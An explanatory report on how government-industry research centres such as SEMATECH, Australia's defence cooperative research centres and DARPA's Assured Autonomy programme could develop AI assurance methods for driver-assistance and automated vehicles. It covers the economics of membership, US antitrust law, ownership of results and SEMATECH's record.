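# Government-industry research centres as a way to produce AI assurance methods

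## What is a government-industry research centre, and what would it do for AI assurance?

A government-industry research centre is an organisation in which a government and several companies, usually with universities, share the cost of research and decide together what to study. The United States backed one, SEMATECH, to help its chipmakers in the late 1980s, and Australia has run a national scheme of such centres since 1990. AI assurance means producing and judging evidence that an AI system has the properties claimed for it, such as safety or reliability. Engineers have long had settled ways of doing this for brakes and conventional software. The methods are much less settled for systems that learn their behaviour from data, and several governments have paid for research on these methods jointly with industry.

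Some driver-assistance systems are hard to check because one large neural network turns sensor data into steering and braking commands, a design the industry calls end-to-end. Older systems split the work into sensing, planning and acting, so an engineer can check each stage against its own limits. Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), in *ADAS L2 developments*, a presentation from the Dutch vehicle authority, explained that end-to-end systems may not meet every requirement of the UN regulation on driver assistance. Fixed limits sometimes fit real driving badly, and traditional tests depend on repeatable behaviour, which the network may not provide.

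The manufacturer can still get approval in the European Union under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows an exemption for new technology if the maker shows that it provides at least as much safety as the requirement it doesn't meet. According to Gouweleeuw and Mostert, the authority audits the company's safety management, checks its simulation tools, tests the car on a track and on public roads, and keeps monitoring the car after approval. The examination is demanding, but one company and one authority work it out for one product, and the approval at first covers only one member state.

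The UN forum that writes vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for cars that do all the driving themselves on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations contain few fixed tests. Manufacturers must show, with a documented argument that an authority or assessor reviews, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, points out that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. One provision requires only that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The reviewer therefore has the hard task of judging whether the manufacturer's evidence about a particular network is good enough.

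Authorities have asked for help with this. Approval bodies and the technical services that test for them "lack a frame of reference" for auditing AI development, according to UNECE's *AI* (2025), a proposal that Britain and Germany put to the same UN forum. The forum set up a working group, which now has until June 2027 to submit its reference document, after a one-year extension recorded in UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The International Organization for Standardization has published a specification on the subject, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), but it covers machine learning in general, does not go into the details of deep neural networks, and is already listed for revision.

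Insurers and purchasing departments, like regulators, need some way to tell good evidence from bad. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, a note from a British trade association, says that insurers have begun to weigh assurance practices when they decide on coverage, and that purchasing departments have begun to write AI governance into contracts. Technical standards for AI are still developing, and DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper from Britain's technology ministry, says it is unclear which of them AI systems and their assessors should meet.

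### Evidence, arguments and standards

The term assurance comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides assurance into measuring, evaluating and communicating. An engineer assessing a network that reads traffic signs might measure how often it misreads a speed limit in heavy rain, evaluate whether that rate is tolerable given the car's other safeguards, and communicate the result in a form that an authority can challenge.

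The usual form is an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Vehicle regulators call it a safety case. For a car that reads road signs, the main claim might be that a misread sign will not cause the car to speed on the roads and in the weather it was designed for. The argument splits that claim into smaller ones: the training images cover the signs the car will meet, the network reads them accurately enough, and a stored map catches most of the remaining errors. Evidence such as an audit of the images or a set of test results supports each smaller claim. BSI, Britain's national standards body, also uses sign recognition as its worked example of how the ISO specification applies. The example covers only errors caused by the network's own shortcomings and assumes that engineers deal with hardware failures separately,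 so even a sound argument about the network is only part of the argument about the car.

Much of the disagreement over an assurance case is likely to concern the steps that connect evidence to claims. Two competent assessors may agree that a system scored 99.9% on a set of test images, but disagree about whether those images resemble real roads closely enough for the score to support a claim about real roads. An assurance method is an agreed way of making and checking such a step.

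Once enough people agree on a method, it can go into a standard, which is a document that sets requirements, terms or test methods and is agreed through a recognised standards body. The British guidance distinguishes several types, from shared vocabularies to performance thresholds. A code of practice or a guideline has less formal standing. So does ISO's document on AI in road vehicles, a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full international standard needs. Regulations bind people because a government applies them, though they may refer to standards for the technical detail.

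Conformity assessment is checking, by the maker or an outside body, that a product or process meets stated requirements. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as a demonstration that "specified requirements" are fulfilled, so an assessor needs written requirements to check against. Who does the checking varies by country. Sidley notes that European authorities must approve a vehicle before anyone may sell it, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles.

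A company can build a persuasive assurance case where no standard exists, and the new UN rules rely on companies doing so. The British guidance is therefore a little too strong in saying that without standards "we have advice, not assurance". Without a standard, however, assessments can be inconsistent, because two authorities can reach opposite verdicts on the same file and have no common text to settle the matter.

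### Creating a method and applying one

Britain already has a sizeable AI assurance industry. DSIT counted more than 524 companies, which employ an estimated 12,500 people and added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The industry's size alone doesn't show that the market is dealing with the problem adequately.

But clients mostly pay these firms to apply a method, in an audit or a round of tests, and to write up the result. Nobody is obviously the customer for research that creates the method. A better way to check whether training images cover the real road would help every carmaker and approval authority, including those that paid nothing towards it. DSIT says that market incentives to invest in new assurance techniques are weak and that Britain has few forums for collaborative research on them. It adds that assurance firms often cannot see how developers build their systems, which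 makes it hard to design tests for the newest systems. Applying a poor method skilfully does not make up for its flaws. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may rely on metrics that could themselves cause harm.

The research side would develop assurance methods that have to be worked out before auditors can offer them as a service. One example comes from *Assured Autonomy*, a programme description by the American defence research agency DARPA. The programme covered vehicles and other machines with learning-enabled components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training data, such as a neural network that reads camera images. DARPA argued that existing safety standards mostly assume a human operator is in the loop, and that current approaches assume a system stops learning once it is in use. The programme aimed for "continual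 assurance", in which engineers provisionally judge safety at the design stage, then monitor and update that judgement as the system and its surroundings change.

One body can do both research and assurance, but the British guidance lists research bodies, such as the Alan Turing Institute, separately from assurance providers. The distinction is useful when judging a centre, because one that audits fifty products with existing techniques may have provided a good service, but it has not produced any new methods.

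### Four ways to organise the research

A grant competition is the simplest way for a government to pay for new methods. DSIT has chosen this approach with its £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. Larger or longer efforts have mostly taken one of four forms.

In a membership consortium, separate and often competing organisations pool money, staff or data for shared research. SEMATECH, for example, began with fourteen American chip companies, and the federal government matched their contributions in the early years. The members steer the programme, so it tends towards precompetitive research, which rivals will share because it does not decide which of them wins customers.

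A time-limited cooperative centre has a stated mission and a closing date. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Cooperative Research Centre Program* describes how the ministry adapted this model after Australia had set up more than 215 cooperative research centres. The ministry chooses the research field, and a chair then recruits founding participants. The centre becomes a company whose board approves projects, and industry must lead every project. The first centre, for Trusted Autonomous Systems, was to receive A$8 million a year from the ministry, up to A$50 million over seven years. The state of Queensland matched this with A$50 million in cash and in-kind contributions (staff time, data, equipment or computing given in place of cash).

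An agency programme pays competing teams of contractors to work on a problem the agency has defined. In Assured Autonomy, for example, DARPA chose the problem and the teams and funded the work, and the companies had no vote on the agenda. The programme is therefore not a jointly governed centre, but it is a useful comparison because it shows what a government can get by buying research outright and keeping control.

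Germany specialises in permanent applied-research institutes, such as those of the Fraunhofer Society. Each Fraunhofer institute has its own staff and laboratories, receives a base grant from federal and state governments, and earns much of the rest of its budget from contracts with companies and public programmes. It can keep a team together after a project ends, which neither a cooperative centre nor an agency programme can guarantee.

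| | Membership consortium | Time-limited cooperative centre | Agency programme | Permanent institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | SEMATECH (US) | Trusted Autonomous Systems (Australia) | DARPA Assured Autonomy (US) | Fraunhofer institutes (Germany) |
| Who pays | Member companies, with matching federal money in the early years | Defence ministry and Queensland, plus participants' contributions | The agency | Federal and state base grant, plus company and public contracts |
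| Who sets the agenda | Members, through the board | Ministry sets the field; the centre's board approves projects | The agency's programme manager | The institute, within what its clients will fund |
| Who does the work | Central staff, many on loan from members, and outside contractors | Companies, with universities and public research agencies | Contractor teams from companies and universities | The institute's own staff |
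| Who owns the results | Usually the consortium, with licences for members | Generally the company in the project; the ministry may use them for research free of royalties | Usually the contractors, with rights for the government; DARPA promised public tools | Depends on the contract; often the institute, with rights of use for the client |
| When the money ends | Federal share ended in 1996; dues last as long as members stay | After 5 to 7 years, with one possible extension of up to 3 | When the programme's fixed term runs out | No set date for the base grant; each contract has its own |

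Two rows of the table matter more for assurance than for most research. The Australian programme generally leaves ownership with the company in the project. That makes sense for a new underwater vehicle, but it is awkward for an assurance method, because much of the method's value comes from rival makers and their regulator all using it. The owner can license the method widely or publish it, but someone has to arrange that.

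The other difficulty is that a centre has a closing date, so one that produces a good method in its fifth year may have closed before the relevant committee takes it up. According to Inside Global Tech, the UN working group on automated driving had been drafting its rules since 2019, and they were adopted in June 2026. That is about as long as an Australian defence centre normally lasts. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that the drafters' companion guide to interpreting the rules will reach a vote in March 2027 at the earliest.

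### Four tests of a centre

A centre's payment and ownership arrangements are easy to look up, but its usefulness for AI assurance is harder to establish. There are four tests of that usefulness: whether the centre shares knowledge, how independent it is, how much it risks capture, and whether its results are adopted.

Knowledge sharing concerns whether a project's findings stay with the company that ran it, reach the other participants, or spread to organisations that paid nothing. Economists call the benefit to those organisations a spillover. The most valuable findings for assurance are often about failures, so it matters whether participants share their failures as well as their successes.

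A centre is independent to the extent that it can investigate awkward questions about a company and publish unwelcome findings without that company's consent. Much of this is visible in its founding documents, which determine who appoints the board, who controls the data and who can delay publication.

Capture occurs when a public or shared body drifts towards serving the interests of the companies it studies or oversees. It is a separate test because a centre with excellent rules on its first day can still drift, for instance as its staff come to depend on a few companies for data and future contracts. Evidence of capture takes years to appear, and often the evidence is that some studies were never proposed.

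A research result is adopted when a company, regulator, buyer or standards body starts using it, which research managers call transition. A method has clearly been adopted if an approval authority relies on it or a published standard includes it. Papers and software downloads are weaker evidence, because they show interest in a method but not whether anyone has based a safety decision on it.

A centre can do well on one test at the expense of another. For example, if companies can veto publication, they will probably share more of their failure data with the centre, but it will be less free to tell anyone else what it learned.

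## Why would competing companies share assurance research, and what do they hold back?

Two carmakers that compete for the same buyers both have to show that a network reads road signs well enough. Doing the research once and sharing it is cheaper than doing it twice. Flamm and Wang call this motive "information sharing" in *SEMATECH Revisited*, an economic study of the American chip consortium. It applies even if each company could keep its own results completely secret.

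Coordinating research budgets is different from sharing results, and it matters when results leak. When a carmaker develops a better test, rivals get some of the benefit through conference papers and staff who change jobs. The carmaker has no reason to count its rivals' gains when it sets its research budget, so it spends less than would be best for the industry as a whole. Companies that set their budgets together can count those gains, and they generally earn more as a result.

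Joint budgets don't always increase research, though. The models that Flamm and Wang review predict an increase when a lot of a company's research leaks to other companies. They predict a decrease when little leaks, because a company's research then mostly wins customers from its partners, who would rather it did less. In these models, a joint venture that shares everything produces the most useful research of any arrangement if contributions are binding, but the least if each member decides how much to pay, because members then leave the paying to others and still take the results.

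### When joining pays

Flamm and Wang's appendix contains a simple model of the decision to join. N companies split a research budget S equally, so each pays S/N. Each gets βS of useful research in return, where β (beta) is the value to a member of a dollar of shared research, compared with a dollar that it spends on research of its own. Joining pays if βS is more than S/N, or more simply if

β > 1/N

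In an invented example, ten members of a centre each pay $5 million to fund $50 million of assurance research. If β is 0.5, shared research is worth half as much to a member as its own, perhaps because the centre's problems don't quite match the member's product. Each member then gets research worth $25 million to it for $5 million, a net gain of $20 million. A member would gain from joining at any β above 0.1.

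The $25 million is what the member would have had to spend to learn the same things on its own. A company that would never have done the research saves nothing, so the figure depends partly on what regulators require. The new UN rules on automated driving should raise the figure, since manufacturers now need a documented safety argument.

The appendix assumes that only members benefit. Suppose instead that outsiders get part of the research free, worth φS (phi) to each of them. A company should then compare membership with staying out and taking what leaks, and joining pays only if

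φ < β − 1/N

In the example, the limit is 0.4. At that point an outsider gets $20 million of research for free, the same amount a member gains after paying its dues. This assumes the centre would keep the same budget whether or not the company joins. If the centre would collapse without the company, staying out brings nothing, so the company should join however much research leaks to outsiders. Founders can create this situation by making each company's pledge conditional on the others, although the threat of collapse is weaker once the centre is running.

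Assurance methods are a particularly difficult case because they are most useful when everyone can read them. Publication moves φ towards β, and once the two are equal, no dues are worth paying. Yet if the ten members and twenty other companies each gain $25 million from a published method, the industry gains $750 million from $50 million of research that no single company wants to fund. This is the main economic case for public money. Patents would only partly solve the problem. Flamm and Wang cite Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that even an inventor with a perfect patent may earn less than the invention is worth to society, because the inventor cannot charge every user a different price.

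Public money doesn't automatically make membership worthwhile either. Flamm and Wang note that matching federal funds could push β above 1, since the model measures β per private dollar. In the example, a government that matched the members' $50 million would double the research and raise β from 0.5 to 1, but it would also double φ. If φ was 0.45 before the match, membership was worth only $2.5 million more than staying out, half of what it cost. The match raises that advantage to $5 million, so the company breaks even. If the centre publishes everything, the advantage stays at zero whatever the match. The government must then pay the whole cost, as DARPA did in Assured Autonomy, or the members must get something that outsiders can't, such as earlier access, a vote on what the centre studies, or engineers who learned the method by helping to develop it.

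Another simplification in the model is that shared research replaces research the members would have done themselves. Flamm and Wang give a counterexample in which two companies must each complete three preliminary projects before starting on their own products. Splitting the preliminary costs makes the later projects worthwhile, so total research rises. A shared simulator or an agreed way of counting misread signs could likewise make it worthwhile for a company to develop its own assurance case.

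### Research that can expose a member's own product

Assurance research can show that a member's own product is dangerous, which SEMATECH's research on chipmaking equipment was unlikely to do. Suppose each member of the illustrative centre faces a 20% chance that the research finds a fault in its own system, and that the recall, delayed approval and lawsuits would cost it $100 million. The expected cost is $20 million, which cancels the whole net gain from joining.

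The risk also differs between companies. A company that puts the chance at 5% expects to gain $15 million, while one that puts it at 40% expects to lose $20 million. The companies with the weakest systems therefore have the most reason to stay away, and a centre that relies on volunteers may end up studying the safest products on the market.

But some of that $100 million may be avoidable. If the fault would have come to light anyway, in a crash or an approval test, the centre has only brought the cost forward. A member that hears about it privately and early may even save money by fixing it before more cars are on the road. Discovery becomes costly if a rival, a regulator or a newspaper learns about the fault before the company has dealt with it. A centre can reduce that risk by reporting to the affected member first. An authority could also require the same test of every manufacturer, so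 that a company couldn't avoid the result by staying out of the centre.

Members can also protect themselves without leaving. A carmaker could send the centre recordings of ordinary motorway driving but withhold those of near misses, or vote for projects on general theory and against those that compare products. Either would be hard to spot from outside, because the centre would still have its full membership and plenty of data.

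### Evidence from Japan

The largest body of evidence on whether joint research works comes from Japan, where the government sponsored consortia for decades. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara collected data on nearly all the government-sponsored company consortia formed there between 1980 and 1992, of which about 145 had usable data. They counted each member's patents in the consortium's field before, during and after the project, and compared them with the patents of similar companies that had not taken part. They needed the comparison because strong companies tend to join consortia, and because a government may choose fields in which patenting was about to rise anyway.

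Patenting also rose among companies that stayed out, so a simple before-and-after count would have been misleading, but it rose more among members. Branstetter and Sakakibara first estimated large gains, but their estimate fell to about 5% when they allowed for lasting differences between companies and projects. It is based on American patents, which Japanese companies tended to seek only for their more promising ideas. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, had already found that frequent participants spent more on research and got more out of it, partly because knowledge passed between members. Estimates for SEMATECH suggest that its members spent less on research, though these are very uncertain.

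Consortia did better when their members worked on similar technology, which the economists measured by how closely the members' patents overlapped. In one of their estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in overlap went with roughly 14% more patents. Competition between members seemed to hurt, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of markets they shared went with about 8% fewer patents. Theory predicts this, because when close rivals all cut their costs, prices fall and customers get most of the benefit, so the companies have less reason to put effort in. But only the effect of similar technology remained statistically significant in the stricter tests.

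A survey of research managers, covering a smaller group of projects, found that consortia that did more basic research also had better results. Running the work from a central laboratory made no clear difference, and the size of the budget made little or none. Branstetter and Sakakibara conclude that a consortium's design matters more than its budget, but concede that poor spending data could also explain why budgets seemed to matter so little.

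For assurance, these findings favour drawing members from different industries. Carmakers have similar technology but compete directly, as do the leading AI companies. A carmaker, an aircraft maker and a railway supplier that all use neural networks to process camera images would have similar technology without being rivals. They could work on a fairly basic question, such as how to tell when a network is receiving images unlike those it was trained on. The evidence is indirect, though. A patent count is a reasonable measure of invention in electronics or chemicals, but a very good assurance method might never produce a patent, and a 5% gain in patents is little help in judging whether a regulator would trust the result.

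### What American competition law allows

Joint research between competitors can look like collusion. Under American antitrust law, a private party that proves illegal collusion can normally recover three times its losses. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SEMATECH*, this risk discouraged joint research until Congress, impressed by a successful Japanese chip consortium, passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984. Congress later added a finding, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Rule of reason standard*, that the antitrust laws "may have been mistakenly perceived" to inhibit useful cooperation.

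The Act, amended as the U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, requires courts to judge a research venture by its actual effects on competition, under what lawyers call the rule of reason, rather than treat it as automatically illegal. Ventures are still subject to antitrust law, but the Act can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses. The U.S. Department of Justice explains that the rule of reason applies automatically, while the limit on damages requires the venture to notify the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of its founding agreement. The government then publishes a notice that names the members and describes their work in general terms.

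An assurance consortium fits the Act's definition of a joint venture, which includes testing basic engineering techniques and exchanging research information. The definition excludes exchanging price, cost or sales information that the research doesn't need, agreeing to divide up a market, and most agreements that restrict how members produce or sell their own products. For example, three AI companies could develop a test for dangerous behaviour together and have the Act's protection. If they also agreed not to release any model that failed the test, the Act wouldn't cover that agreement. It might still be lawful, but the companies would have to defend it under the ordinary rules and would risk triple damages.

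Companies can also lose some protection when a method moves to a standards committee. Congress extended the Act to standards bodies in 2004, but the limit on damages covers the body itself, not companies that have employees on its committees and stand to benefit from the standard. A carmaker could therefore have less protection while helping to write a standard than it had in the consortium that developed the method.

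The dispute between AI companies and antitrust officials in the autumn of 2026 was mostly about agreements to slow AI development, and only partly about research. In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). AI users in Florida and California then sued those three companies and SpaceX, alleging that the companies restrained competition by publicly agreeing to slow development (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*).

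AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Some proposals are narrower. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill that would protect only the sharing of threat information, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an earlier attempt to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill.

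*AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of antitrust experts convened by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, on agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed exempting such agreements from antitrust law but thought official guidance would help. One cited the Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers* decision, which rejected public safety as a defence for engineers who had banned competitive bidding. Another warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Several suggested that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a specific plan.

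A centre that develops test methods and leaves each company to decide what to do with the results needs much less than the companies asked for. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The text of the Act supports that view for research of this kind. General guidance is less settled. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the two agencies are updating their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they last issued in 2000. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, has asked them to presume that research collaborations are acceptable if the members' combined market share is below 25%. Smaller firms could use such a rule, but the leading AI companies together would probably exceed the limit.

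### Ownership, secrecy and publication

The Act leaves most questions about ownership to the members. They may run the venture "on a protected and proprietary basis", apply for patents and license the results, and they don't have to publish. Research contracts usually distinguish the intellectual property each member brings to a project (the background) from what the project creates (the foreground). A member normally keeps ownership of its background and lets its partners use it only for the project. The foreground may belong to the centre, to the member that did the work or to all members jointly, and members that don't own it often receive a licence.

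Japan's experience shows how an ownership rule can affect what companies contribute. Before 1990 the government assigned many of the patents from consortium research to the consortium rather than to its member companies. Branstetter and Sakakibara found that the members' lead in patenting levelled off or shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when most consortia were closing, and then grew strongly. They suspect that companies saved their discoveries until they could patent them in their own names, though companies may simply have needed time to build on what they had learned. Interviews with companies gave them more direct evidence of holding back, as members often ran parallel research in-house when a technology looked commercially promising.

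Australia's defence centres generally give ownership to the company that does the work. This removes the reason to wait, but it works poorly for assurance methods because rivals need to use them too. Few companies are likely to earn much by licensing a method anyway. The centre could own the method and license it free of charge, while members keep the rights to any products they build with it.

The data that members contribute are usually more sensitive than the method. A carmaker's recordings of near misses reveal its system's weaknesses, and perhaps how the system works. The centre's own staff can hold the recordings and show each member its own results beside an industry average. Members would probably contribute more data this way, but outsiders could not check the analysis, and engineers on loan from a rival could not safely work on it. AI companies have similar worries, and some redact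 evidence before outside assessors publish it. There is also a good technical reason to keep test images secret. If the centre publishes them, developers can train on them, and a high score no longer shows how a network handles images it hasn't seen. The centre can still publish the method.

Contracts usually also give members time, often a month or more, to read a paper before the centre publishes it. Members can then remove trade secrets or file a patent application, which in most countries must be filed before the invention becomes public. The wording needs care, because a member that may keep asking for more time can in effect block the paper. A contract could let a member cut its trade secrets but not the finding that its product failed. In the illustrative centre, however, a member with $100 million at stake might well refuse to sign such a contract.

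## What did SEMATECH achieve, and how do we know?

SEMATECH mostly tested the chipmaking machines its members bought rather than their own chips, so members had little reason to fear that joint research would expose their products. Of everything it produced, its common methods for judging those machines come closest to assurance, and one of them became a standard that the industry still maintains. SEMATECH is better known for its association with the recovery of the American chip industry in the 1990s, but its part in that recovery is much harder to establish.

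### From a shared factory to better machines

In the 1980s American chipmakers were losing their market to Japan. A Defense Department task force reported in 1987 that Japanese companies led in 12 of about two dozen chip products and processes, and American companies in about half as many. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that American plants got 80% to 90% of their silicon wafers through the production line, while Japanese plants got 98% through. He said Japanese plants also processed two to three times as many wafers in a given time with the same equipment.

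Fourteen companies founded SEMATECH in August 1987 to close that gap. Congress gave it $100 million a year, which the members matched. Each member owed 1% of its chip sales, but at least $1 million and at most $15 million (Irwin and Klenow 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). Moore put the total federal contribution at about $850 million. More than half of the technical staff were engineers on loan from members, typically for two years.

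DARPA oversaw the federal money. It approved the annual operating plans and attended board meetings but was not a board member. But Congress wanted companies to lead, so it limited the Defense Department's power to change the research programme (GAO, *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH*, 1992). GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits federal spending for Congress.

SEMATECH first planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house, using a factory to demonstrate advanced manufacturing. Progress was slow. Some members expected to receive the next generation of chip technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. Moore recalled that SEMATECH could do little to improve manufacturing unless it ran a factory at full volume. DARPA also had doubts about the plan, and before it provided funds in May 1988, it made SEMATECH promise to produce a detailed operating plan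 and spend at least 20% of the budget on outside research.

In 1989 SEMATECH learned from an internal study that its members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. Such low sales threatened the suppliers' survival. The American share of world equipment sales fell most steeply in lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on silicon, from 71% in 1983 to 29% in 1988, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990).

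SEMATECH moved money to the suppliers and dropped its work on testing and packaging finished chips. By 1991 about half of its budget went to outside research, and its factory ran at about 60% of capacity. GAO concluded that if SEMATECH had properly studied the suppliers at the start, it would have sent them money sooner and might have built a cheaper facility.

Some members disliked the change. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris left at about the same time or a year later (accounts differ). All three complained that SEMATECH had shifted from developing chipmaking processes to giving cash to equipment companies. Few American companies wanted to take their places. GAO interviewed executives of ten chipmakers outside the consortium, and most said their companies were too small to afford the $1 million minimum.

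SEMATECH also gave up some of its members' privileges. At first, a supplier that improved a machine with SEMATECH's money could sell it only to members for a year. Suppliers objected because they needed foreign customers to survive, and Japan bought 42% of the world's chipmaking equipment in 1991. That year SEMATECH reduced the privilege to a right to order and receive new machines first. Suppliers could then sell to anyone, including the members' Japanese competitors. This helped the suppliers but gave chipmakers more reason to stay out of SEMATECH and pay nothing.

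Federal funding ended in 1996 by mutual agreement. By then SEMATECH had begun to work with foreign chipmakers on equipment for larger wafers, and in 1999 it reorganised as International SEMATECH, with eight American and five foreign members. It later took subsidies from Texas and New York (Flamm 2009, *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*). In the mid-2010s a state university institute in Albany, New York, absorbed what remained of the consortium.

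### What the economists measured

American companies had regained much of their market share by the late 1990s, and Moore gave SEMATECH part of the credit. But Irwin and Klenow note that SEMATECH began around the same time as a large fall in the dollar, a trade agreement that restrained Japanese competition, and a shift in demand from memory chips to microprocessors. These could explain most of the recovery. SEMATECH's original goal was world leadership, but in 1992 GAO expected American companies only to match Japan in equipment by the end of that year, and still to spend more to make each chip because more of their chips were faulty.

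Economists have therefore asked narrower questions. Flamm and Wang counted only three rigorous studies of SEMATECH before their own. Link, Teece and Finan estimated the members' rate of return on a sample of SEMATECH projects completed by April 1993. They did not try to measure benefits to non-members, or whether members changed their own research spending. Their sample may also overstate the return, because it leaves out abandoned projects.

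In a 1996 doctoral thesis, John Horrigan instead used an event study, checking whether companies' share prices moved unusually when SEMATECH made technical announcements. Members that both made chips and built products with them, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, gained strongly, while specialised chipmakers such as Intel gained little. There was some evidence that non-members gained too, which suggests spillovers. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so this is evidence of anticipated benefits only.

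Irwin and Klenow studied SEMATECH's effect on its members' research spending. They expected spending to fall if SEMATECH mainly prevented duplicated work, and to rise if it mainly coordinated research budgets, though by no more than the members' dues of about 1% of sales. They collected financial accounts from 71 companies for 1970 to 1993 and compared members' research spending, as a share of sales, with that of non-members. The comparison adjusted for each company's usual research spending, its age and the state of the industry that year.

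Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership cut members' research spending by about 1.4% of sales, or roughly $300 million in 1991. They thought members were getting the same knowledge for less money and would have had good reason to cooperate without a subsidy. But their sample included only six of the 14 members, and their estimates for investment and productivity were too imprecise to be useful. When they asked all 14 members, five replied. Three said SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

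Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and found serious errors. The published table had swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. One estimate was a hundred times too large. They could not reproduce most of the standard errors, which measure how uncertain each estimate is. They also found that 12 of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making or designing chips.

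Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and five more years of data, but the results became less certain. In one version of the analysis, SEMATECH reduced its members' long-run research spending by an estimated 4.4% of sales, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. That is compatible with a very large cut, no change or a substantial increase. Some other versions showed a statistically significant cut, and Flamm and Wang tentatively conclude that members spent somewhat less. At the symposium, Flamm put the difference at about zero.

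Even a precise estimate of SEMATECH's effect on its members' spending would be little help in judging whether it was worth its cost, because useful joint research can either lower or raise that spending.

### Private value and public value

The best evidence that SEMATECH helped its members is that they contributed more to it after the subsidy ended than they had before. Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production while contributing about $17 million a year, according to a 1992 press report that Irwin and Klenow cite. Flamm and Wang write that the only certain thing about the consortium is that it was valuable to many of its members.

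Whether the government spent its roughly $850 million well depends on what the public received that it would not have received anyway. If the members would have paid for the same research themselves, the subsidy mostly saved them money. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who chaired the symposium session, thought SEMATECH would probably not have formed without the government. His opinion is informed, but nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

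The dues also leave out spillovers to computer buyers and non-members, so the public value could be much larger than the private value. It could also be smaller, if members gained partly by taking sales from American companies that could not afford to join. Moore argued that the government had made a very good investment because Intel by then paid more tax every quarter than the government had spent on SEMATECH in total. But Intel would have paid a lot of tax even without SEMATECH, so its total tax bill doesn't show how much the government gained from the investment.

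An assurance centre could pass the same market test for a worse reason, if companies renewed their membership because the centre reassured their customers and never found anything wrong.

### Common ways to judge a machine

Before a chipmaker relies on a new machine, it has to "qualify" the machine by showing that it performs as required in production. Much of this work is the same in every company. SEMATECH developed common methods for evaluating, improving and qualifying equipment and its software. GAO thought SEMATECH was well placed to do this because its members had about 80% of American chipmaking capacity. One member told GAO that the industry would not have adopted common standards and practices if the companies had kept acting alone.

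SEMATECH's most expensive project was a trial of 14 lithography machines made by GCA, an American supplier. SEMATECH paid for the machines and placed them in the factories of four members, who provided the staff and facilities. It wanted to use data from different working environments to improve the machines' performance and reliability. A centre could test a driver-assistance network in much the same way, by running it in several makers' cars and in different climates.

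Through this cooperation, many members also found that they had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems. In an earlier GAO survey that Irwin and Klenow cite, several executives said that knowledge spread most easily from person to person, and that lending engineers to the consortium had helped. All this is testimony from people who had paid for SEMATECH. GAO's two reports contain many such opinions, but no before-and-after comparison of how often the machines broke down.

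The history of one method is clearer. Chipmakers traditionally chose machines largely by the price of buying and installing them, which can be misleading if a cheap machine is often out of order. SEMATECH developed a model of the "cost of ownership" that covers the machine's whole life. Its basic formula appears in a study of how the industry used the model, by Wouters and Sandholzer, in *Management accounting and R&D cooperation*. In slightly simplified notation it is

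cost per good wafer = (F + V + L) / (T × U × Y)

F is the machine's fixed cost for a year, V is its running cost and L is the cost of the wafers it ruins. T is the number of wafers it could process if it never stopped, U is the share of time it runs, and Y is the share of wafers that come out good.

Suppose a machine costs $3.5 million a year and could process 438,000 wafers a year if it ran all the time. It runs 80% of the time, and 95% of the wafers it processes are good, so it produces 332,880 good wafers at about $10.51 each. A rival machine costs $400,000 a year less, but it breaks down more often and runs only 60% of the time. If everything else is the same, it produces 249,660 good wafers at about $12.42 each.

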